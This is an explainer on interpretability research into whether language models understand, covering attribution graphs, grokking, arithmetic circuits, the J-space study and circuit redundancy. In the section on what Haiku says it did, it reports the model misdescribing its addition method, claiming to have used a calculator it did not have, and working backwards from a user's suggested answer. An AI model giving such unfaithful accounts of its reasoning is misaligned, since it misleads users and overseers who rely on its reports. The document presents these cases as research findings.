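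From this network they draw an attribution graph, which shows how the prompt's tokens, the active features and the error nodes contribute to the next token. The strength of the link from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight between the two. To take invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature would contribute 1 to it. Adding up all the incoming links gives the target's value before the threshold.

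Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes and links that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way to automate the grouping, but its tests covered only 15 reference graphs and one model.

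The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model could reach the same output through different steps. Researchers test the hypothesis by suppressing or swapping groups of features in the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Haiku and got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they call a biased sample. One reason for the failures is that the graphs take the attention weights as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and the model later predicts "Sally" after "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction comes from the first "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Outsiders can't repeat the work on Haiku, but they can use the method on open-weight models, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*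 (2026) does with Google's Gemma 3, which takes both images and text.

### A diagnosis missing from the prompt

Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked Haiku which other symptom they should ask about if they could choose only one. Its most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria", which is protein in the urine. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure, but both answers point to it.

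According to the attribution graph, features for the patient's condition and symptoms activated a group of features for preeclampsia. The pregnancy features contributed most, followed by those for blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the disease, including the two that Haiku was most likely to name. At the same time, the symptom features activated features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can also cause pain in that part of the abdomen.

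When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features in Haiku itself, the features for other signs of preeclampsia switched off too. Haiku's most likely answer became "decreased appetite", a common symptom of gallbladder problems. This is better evidence than a nonsensical answer would have been, because the new answer fits the other diagnosis the model had also represented.

In this case, Haiku combined several clues to reach preeclampsia, then recalled other symptoms of the condition, using associations it had learned in training for both steps. That is more than matching the prompt to a memorised exam question. But a general procedure for diagnosis would also have to work out which question best separates the possible diseases, and the case doesn't show that Haiku did this.

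In another of their cases, a 45-year-old man was tired and short of breath, and his ankles were swollen. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, an excellent way to tell heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. But the features for acute coronary syndrome got only weak input from any of the listed symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses at all, though a doctor reading the answer would have had no reason to doubt that it had.

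### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses two methods to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It identifies the state as Texas and then retrieves the capital of Texas, and it also associates Dallas directly with Austin.

On the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features made Haiku name other state capitals, while suppressing the features for naming a capital made it say something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

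The shortcut consists of direct positive links from the Dallas features to "Austin". The swap left the Dallas features alone, so the shortcut should still have favoured "Austin", but the answer changed anyway. This shows that the middle step can control the output, at least at the swap strength the researchers used. Some swaps had to be stronger, particularly when the new place wasn't a US state, which suggests that the route works better for states than for other places.

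The shortcut is plain recall. The longer route also relies on recalled facts, but it combines them in a way that works for more than one state, so the model doesn't need a separate memory for every city. This generality is modest, because no rule leads from "Texas" to "Austin" and the model still has to memorise each capital.

### How a small network discovers a rule

Arithmetic is a better place to look for a general procedure, because one short rule covers every case. The clearest example is still the small transformer that learned to add modulo 113, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. During training, the model suddenly moved from memorised answers to a general rule, a change researchers call "grokking".

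The network learned the rule gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, before its scores on new sums rose suddenly.

The penalty on large weights favoured the rule because it needs smaller weights than a long list of answers. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never grokked. With enough training data, they improved on old and new sums together, with no delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

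### Adding by turning

The rule treats each number as a position on a circle. For a number n, the network stores the cosine and sine of the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that training settles on. To add a and b, the attention heads and the multilayer perceptron combine these values:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

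The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Finding the time six hours after eight o'clock is a simple example. With 12 numbers and k = 1, each step is 30 degrees, so 8 sits at 240 degrees and 6 at 180. The cosine of the combined angle is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The combined angle is therefore 60 degrees, which is the position of 2, the correct answer. The answer 2 scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

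One circle like this isn't enough for 113 numbers. Consecutive numbers would be about 3 degrees apart, so an answer that was off by one would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first, consecutive numbers are about 45 degrees apart, but numbers that differ by 8 almost coincide. On the second, numbers that differ by 8 are nearly opposite each other. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

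Nanda and colleagues checked that the network depended on these circles. Removing any one of the five made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five improved them, cutting the training penalty by 70%. The procedure is general, since it covers every possible sum and the network learned it from only 30% of them. It is also very narrow, because the network can do nothing with numbers except add them on these circles.

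Researchers can miss a rule like this if they look for the wrong pattern. Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime number, but the results looked messy, and earlier work suggested that multiplication used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the mess came from analysing multiplication with mathematics suited to addition. The network turns multiplication into addition by adding exponents, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which is 1, the same as the remainder when 2 × 4 = 8 is divided by 7. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even for addition, the circuit can vary with the training settings.

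### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku was not trained only to add, and its method is less tidy. Ameisen and colleagues found that it computes 36 + 59 along two main paths in parallel. One path estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other path works out only the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and indicates that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

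The feature for "6 and 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the model needs such entries as a step between reading two numbers and representing their sum. A single feature that reads the numbers directly can't respond to every pair that adds up to 5 without also responding to other pairs. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold, so if it responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

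Suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98. The estimate was unaffected, but the last digit was now the one you would get from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. So the two paths are clearly separate, but the graph doesn't fully show how the last digit arises.

The same table entry, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a list of astronomical observations, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6, so the next number was 45. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, which is the volume number (36) plus the year before the journal's founding (1959). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 and 9" feature with one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

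Haiku's addition mixes all three kinds of step. The model recalls the last digit and uses a heuristic to estimate the total. Together, these can give an exact answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, since only one number that close has the right last digit. The combination therefore does much of what a general procedure for two-digit sums would do, which neither step can do alone. The model also uses this combination on problems that don't look like sums.

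### What Haiku says it did

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the attribution graph shows a different method. The researchers found the same two paths when they traced the sum in the longer conversation that included this question.

Haiku may have learned to add and to explain addition separately. It would have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, while training shaped how it adds without giving it a description of that method. Haiku's explanation correctly proves that the answer is 95 but is wrong about how Haiku reached it. People also struggle to describe how they do things they do well, so the mismatch doesn't show that Haiku fails to understand addition, but it does mean that nobody can find out whether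 Haiku understands addition just by asking it.

The reasoning that a model writes *before* it answers can also be misleading, though it isn't always. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 for a longer problem, the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. But it could not compute the cosine of 23,423. In one test it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

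In another test, the user said that the answer to the whole problem was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards and reported a cosine of 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. A wrong suggestion did not change the final answer to the square root problem. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses attribution graphs to look for mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its internal computation.

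### A bag of heuristics

Haiku's two paths fit an earlier finding by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024). *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* traced arithmetic in several language models to a small set of neurons, each of which follows a simple rule. For example, a neuron might respond when the first number falls within a certain range, and make some answers more likely. The right answer gets support from many neurons, and no single neuron determines it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither memorised answers nor a robust algorithm.

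The researchers examined the model at different points in training and found that the heuristics developed slowly. At each stage, disabling a few of those relevant to a problem greatly reduced accuracy. There was no sign of a second method taking over, as there was in the networks that grokked. This suggests that the heuristics are not a leftover from early training with a proper algorithm running alongside them. Deng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about multiplication in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*. The models they studied first learned shortcuts that depend on very few of the input tokens, and later added more complex ones.

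In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe something much closer to an algorithm. They found that three mid-sized models arrange numbers along a helix, a shape that combines a straight line with circles. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their helices, in the same way as the small network that turned numbers into angles.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because whether a set of heuristics amounts to a procedure depends on how well they work together. A neuron that responds whenever the sum is even is a heuristic by itself, but it also gives the sum's position on a circle with two points. Ameisen and colleagues think that Haiku's features are roughly high- and low-precision versions of the helix method, although some, such as a feature for numbers starting with 95, don't fit on any circle.

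### The same sum for months and weekdays

When asked what month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, usually answers February. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. Earlier research had found that the model represents the months in a circle, but it does not get the answer by moving six places around that circle.

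The researchers located the addition in layer 18. When they swapped in the starting month from another question just before that layer's multilayer perceptron, the model gave the answer they predicted almost every time. When they made the swap just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had already combined the two inputs. The answer appeared on a circle of months only later, in layers 22 to 25.

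Swapping activations between different tasks gave more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues moved the activations for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. They also moved activations from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, expecting the answer 14. Swaps like this produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. The model also distinguished a sum of 3 from a sum of 15, even though both stand for March.

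The extra 100 probably arises because the model represents sums on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. All of these divide evenly into 100, so 14 and 114 fall in the same place on every circle. Sums of months never reach 100, so the model can add months without distinguishing between the two.

That layer's role in addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. They form groups, one for each kind of circle. One pair responds to whether the sum is odd or even, and disabling those two neurons made the model more likely to be off by one. Disabling all 28 cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the neurons in that part of the layer except these 28 left accuracy at 86%. Of the 28, 16 passed the same test of importance for months and 15 for weekdays.

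The model reuses one method for adding numbers, months, weekdays and hours, and the method gives predictable answers when researchers feed it inputs from another task. This is the best evidence here for a general procedure inside an actual language model, because a list of memorised calendar facts would not behave this way. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward, and they did not work out how the model turns a sum of 14 into February, a last step that could be simple recall.

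It is also where the model often goes wrong. Llama answered 82% of the questions about months correctly when the offset was at most 12, and most of its mistakes came when the count passed December. On questions it got wrong, the activations still led to the right sum (30 for twenty months after October, for example) in 63% of the swaps. Someone who saw only the wrong month could not tell that the model had added correctly. The addition may well be what Queloz and Beckmann call sound circuitry, which gives reliable answers when the model uses it properly.

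## Is there one place in a model where understanding happens?

Llama adds numbers, months and weekdays with mostly the same few neurons. Two findings from 2026 seem to conflict on whether a model also has a single part that handles everything it understands. Researchers at Anthropic found a small set of internal representations that Claude can name, hold on to and reason with, and showed that Claude's more demanding tasks depend on them. Another group found that GPT-2 contains many circuits for the same simple task, and that these circuits have almost nothing in common.

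"Understanding" still means semantic understanding, and "disclosed" means discovered by researchers. Outsiders can fully check only the GPT-2 finding, because Claude's weights are closed.

### The Jacobian lens

According to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of conscious access, the brain consists largely of specialised systems that work in parallel. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that all these systems can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic drew on this theory to ask whether Claude has representations that do the same job as the workspace. They took no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

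They began with the property easiest to define for a language model, which is that people can usually put the contents of the workspace into words. They therefore looked for activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what happens when the residual stream changes slightly at one layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream, at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, which gives the rate at which each number in the final stream changes with each number in the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged many such tables:

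J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at position t′, where t′ is t or a later position. The fraction is the Jacobian, and E is the average over all such pairs of positions in a thousand prompts that resemble ordinary training text. This gives one table, J_ℓ, for each layer.

The averaging matters because an activation can promote a word for reasons specific to one prompt. A representation of spiders makes "eight" more likely if the question is about legs, but not if it is about silk. Averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts mostly removes such effects, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model say certain words.

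To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then treat the result as if it had come from the last layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the model's final table of token scores, and norm is a rescaling step. The researchers then look at the tokens with the highest scores. Tuomi's readings of Phi-2 used W_U without J_ℓ. This works well in late layers but becomes unreliable in earlier ones, because the layers in between change the model's representations.

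The lens gives each token its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, points out that the J-space is not "a hidden room" in the network. Its directions lie in the same residual stream as everything else.

### Testing what the J-space does

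Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested whether the model can report what is in the J-space, control it on request, reason with it, use it for many different tasks, and do routine work without it.

For the first test, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was near the top of the lens reading. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the soccer and rugby directions, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. Across fourteen categories, swaps like this put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

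This is weak evidence on its own because Gurnee and colleagues designed the lens to find directions that promote words. So they built a vector for each concept without the lens, using the model's activations when it is asked to talk about that concept. They split this vector into a J-space part, which typically held only 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part worked 59% of the time, while swapping the remainder at equal strength worked 5%.

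To test control, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Claude copied the sentence normally, but "orange" topped the lens readings in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the readings, followed by "seven" at later layers. Telling the model to ignore a concept produced a weaker signal than telling it to think about the concept, but a stronger one than never mentioning it.

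The tests of reasoning used questions with an unspoken middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model first has to work out that the animal is a spider. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the matching answer for 70% of 50 questions in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and for 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals worked at an earlier depth in the model than swapping the answers. If the animal swap had worked only because the ant direction contained a bit of "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

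Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison between the J-space part and the remainder on 90 two-step questions. The last column of the table shows the results of swapping the remainder while holding the relevant J-space directions at their original values, which kept the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

| What the model had to do | Swap of lens directions | Swap of J-space part | Swap of remainder | Remainder, J-space held fixed |
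|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item it had thought of | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the first row, a swap counts as successful if the new item reached the top five, while in the second it had to come first. In both cases, a small part of the representation accounted for most of the effect.

The evidence that many different tasks use the same representation was more mixed. Replacing "France" with "China" in a single swap changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia, so at least three procedures must have used the same representation. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps produced the right answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The failures mostly involved concepts that were only faintly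 present in the lens before the swap, so either the model handles them elsewhere or the lens has the wrong direction for them.

### Fluent writing without the J-space

The fifth property bears most directly on whether models understand the text they generate. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish, without saying which language it was, and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked, Claude named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The lens showed "Spanish" in all four tasks, so someone relying on the lens alone would have wrongly concluded that all four depended on that representation.

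Sometimes information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. To break lines at a consistent width, Claude has to track how many characters each line contains. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed that answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

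The researchers then suppressed the whole J-space by removing the ten most active lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero. But Claude still did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, judging whether a sentence is grammatical or expresses a positive opinion, and finding answers in a passage. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below the level of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less if it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

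Without the J-space, Claude's prose remained fluent but became more generic. In one document, the right next word depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, but the model wrote a plausible continuation that did not reflect that nationality.

Claude can lose much of its ability to use what it has worked out about a text and still write well. A reader would notice only at the few points where the next word depends on an inference, and even there the text would look bland rather than incoherent. Sceptics are therefore right, at least, that fluent prose is poor evidence of understanding.

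But the experiment does not show that fluent writing involves no understanding. Claude could still find an answer in a passage and spot a sentence in the wrong language, which a school would count as comprehension. It mainly lost the ability to use something it had inferred for another purpose. In people these abilities usually go together, so we rarely have to decide which of them we mean by "understanding", as we do with Claude.

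Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't predict in advance which tasks will need the J-space. They call the tasks that survive without it "automatic", and suggest that one could *define* automatic processing in a language model as whatever doesn't need the J-space. That would make it true by definition that automatic tasks survive.

Part of the difference may be whether the model chooses an answer or produces one. On the benchmarks where performance held up, the model could pick its answer from a list, a passage or a few fixed labels. Performance fell sharply on trivia questions, where the model had to produce the answer itself, even though they test recall of facts much as multiple-choice exams do. This can't be the whole explanation, because continuing a Spanish passage also means producing text.

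### Is it really a workspace?

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark, partly because the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it. They suggest that a shared workspace may be a general solution for any system that has to reuse its intermediate results.

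They also describe several differences from the brain. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long-range connections, but the J-space shares its units with the model's other processing. Loops between brain areas keep the contents of the human workspace active, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. They grant that having many layers and feeding each new token back into the model may partly make up for the lack of loops.

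In the brain, information also enters the workspace abruptly, and Dehaene and Naccache complained that an early draft of the study hadn't shown this for Claude. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names in a single position. Activations in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled close to those for one country or the other.

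In another experiment that grew out of this exchange, the same concept played different roles at different depths of the J-space, which is a reason not to think of the J-space as a single unit. Claude read a passage that hinted at France through croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was then told either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the France direction from the early part of the J-space had little effect when Claude was told to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different one. Removing the direction from the later part made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

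The closest thing to a physical location for the J-space is a small group of attention heads that copy its contents between token positions. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that do this best, Claude's success rate at reporting a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled random heads. These heads relay information, but nothing suggests that they also interpret it.

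*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a comment by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI. They separate three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that some representations are privileged, in that the model can report them and use them flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form one unified stream, held together by shared mechanisms. The strongest is that this stream has the full structure of a global workspace, including specialised modules that all receive its contents. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim but want more before they accept the second. Only the second and third would give a model anything like a single place where understanding happens.

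They also doubt that the J-space, as currently defined, has the right boundaries. The lens has one direction per token, so "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have their own direction, while "sheepdog" may have none. If Claude has a true workspace, it probably contains concepts, which the J-space only approximates.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a more serious one. A lens reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the three concepts are active, but not how they are related. This is a large gap for semantic understanding, because a list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" is the same whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. The lens therefore cannot show whether the J-space represents the difference. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, how early in training the J-space forms, or whether small models have one.

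Outsiders have begun to check some of this. Anthropic released code for the method and an online demonstration on open-weight models, according to its summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for his invited comment. *J-Space* reports a test of the spider question on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google with 34 layers. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the older method, which uses the final table alone, picked up "spider" only after layer 26. This reproduces the readings but not the swaps, so it shows that the concept is present in Gemma but not that Gemma uses it.

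### Many circuits for the same task

Other researchers have looked for the components that carry out a task, and the evidence suggests that they aren't all in one place. A common test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small does this and found attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. They also found backup heads, which do little until someone disables the usual ones and then do much of the copying. McGrath and colleagues later found the same kind of self-repair elsewhere and named it the hydra effect.

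Backups are compatible with the idea that each task has one main circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set out to test that idea. They treated GPT-2 as a network of about 32,500 links between its attention heads, multilayer perceptrons, input and output. They left the weights alone and trained a set of on-off switches, one per link, to make the following quantity as small as possible:

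L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The first term penalises a circuit for getting the task wrong when all links outside it are off. The second penalises it for using many links, and the third penalises it if the rest of the network can still do the task without it. The last term is new, and penalises it for reusing links from circuits found in earlier searches. The λs set how much each penalty counts.

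With the last penalty in place, Chen and colleagues found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 links, that both picked the right name every time. The circuits shared 96 links, or 4.1% of all the links in either, which is close to what chance would produce. If GPT-2 had only one circuit for the task, the search should have had to reuse its links or fail. As the researchers collected more circuits, up to twenty, the number of links common to all of them kept shrinking. One circuit had just three links, and none of the three was essential, because whichever one the researchers ruled out, the search found another good circuit without it.

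Chen and colleagues argue that this goes beyond backup heads, because their circuits exist side by side in an undamaged model. They attribute this to the number of possible circuits, which grows so fast with network size that finding only one small circuit would be surprising. They still think each circuit found this way is meaningful, as one of many ways the model can do the task.

However, when they removed the first circuit and ran the rest of GPT-2, it chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Yet the rest of GPT-2 contained all but 96 of the second circuit's links. So the second circuit works when everything else is off, but not when about 30,000 other links are on and the first circuit is missing. Those other links may interfere with it, or it may need some of the 96 links it lost. The search also favoured circuits whose removal would cause this kind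 of failure. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-2 *can* do the task with many different circuits, but is weaker evidence that it normally uses them all.

The task is also easy, since the model only has to choose between two names. A procedure for diagnosing preeclampsia may have far fewer substitutes.

### Understanding without a home

Queloz and Beckmann argue, partly from Chen and colleagues' work, that language models are "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality produce each output together. They find this at three levels. What researchers call the Texas feature in Haiku is a group of related features. Within one circuit, several paths may lead to the same answer, as with the two routes from Dallas to Austin. Several circuits may also each be enough for a task.

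They compare a model to a jury that deliberates for several days, with a new panel of jurors every morning. The panels stand for layers, and the table where they leave their notes stands for the residual stream. Each panel reads the earlier panels' notes, adds its own and goes home. Some notes are brilliant and others are mistaken. Nobody is in charge, no juror grasps the whole case, and if one group had stayed away, others might have reached the same verdict.

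If this picture is right, a model may understand what it is doing even when a known sound circuit is idle or it uses a crude rule of thumb. Suppose researchers find a sound circuit for addition and then see the model add correctly while that circuit is idle. The model could be using another sound circuit, and Queloz and Beckmann call it the localisation fallacy to conclude that it is only guessing. A crude rule can also be part of a sound method. Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 included a rough estimate and still gave the exact sum.

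Critics can object that human brains also do many things at once and often have several ways to do the same thing. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, but reply that people's abilities are much better integrated, so treating a person's understanding as one thing rarely misleads us. They think treating a language model's understanding that way often does mislead us, and conclude that understanding in a model need not have any "privileged internal home".

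### Do the two findings conflict?

Anthropic's researchers call the J-space privileged, while Queloz and Beckmann deny that understanding needs a privileged location. Queloz and Beckmann wrote two months after the Anthropic study came out but don't discuss it.

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate intermediate results from the steps that produce and use them. The J-space consists of results, such as "spider". Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons carry out the steps that lead from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight legs. In the jury room, the J-space is a small pile of notes in plain words that most of the jurors read, and Chen and colleagues' circuits are different groups of jurors who can each reach the verdict. The two are compatible, and the France experiment even requires several mechanisms, since one representation fed separate procedures for capitals,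 languages and continents.

So even if the J-space is as important as Gurnee and colleagues think, understanding doesn't happen in it, just as an argument doesn't happen in the notes people take. Much of what we might call understanding, such as keeping a Spanish passage in Spanish, doesn't depend on the J-space.

The two groups may still disagree about whether any part of a model is indispensable. Chen and colleagues could exclude any link in their smallest circuit and still find another circuit that completed the sentence about John and Mary. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Claude almost entirely lost the ability to answer two-step questions. But they removed a whole class of representations, which would disable every circuit that passes its results along in that form, however many there are. The two groups also studied very different models and tasks, and GPT-2 may not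 need anything like a J-space to copy a name.

Researchers could test this by combining the methods on a single open-weight model. They could search for several barely overlapping circuits that complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", then swap the Texas direction for the California one in each. If every circuit switched to Sacramento, the model would have many mechanisms that all depend on one shared representation. If some still produced Austin, those circuits would not depend on that representation, and might instead use a memorised link from Dallas to Austin like the one in Haiku. Such links might also explain some of the failures in Sonnet 4.5, where Gurnee and colleagues' swaps failed on 30% of two-step questions, although a badly placed lens direction would produce the same failures.

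## What do models' failures and successes show about understanding?

Few people can run an experiment like that. Most of us judge a model by what it writes, and outsiders have little else to go on when the model is closed. We tend to conclude that a model doesn't understand something when it makes a mistake that nobody who understood would make, and that it does understand when it answers hard questions correctly, but either conclusion can be wrong.

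"Understanding" again means semantic understanding. "Disclosed" means that researchers discovered the mechanisms behind the failures and successes, though anyone with access to a model can check its behaviour.

### Defining a rhyme and writing one

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme. It correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", and it ended the third line with "soft". When they asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly said no.

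They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that although no exam can cover every use of a concept, a few questions are enough to test people, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and write incorrect haiku, so asking for the definition reveals the misunderstanding.

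In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant piece of text x as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if the following holds for every interpretation f that a human might have:

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers a set of questions that people can get all right only by understanding the concept, but still interprets the concept wrongly. Exams designed for people are therefore reliable tests of a model only if it misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do.

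Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models from 2024 and early 2025 could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but were much worse at using the ones they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time at producing an example that met certain constraints, and 40% of the time at editing a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They got about 27% of the questions on recognising examples wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. The published failure rate for this task is 0.55 because it is scaled so that guessing scores 1.

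The study has no human comparison group, which is a serious weakness. Mancoridis and colleagues rely instead on mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. "Soft" is a good example, but some of the tasks are hard. One is to construct a three-by-three game with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). Plenty of economics students could define Pareto optimality and still fail this task.

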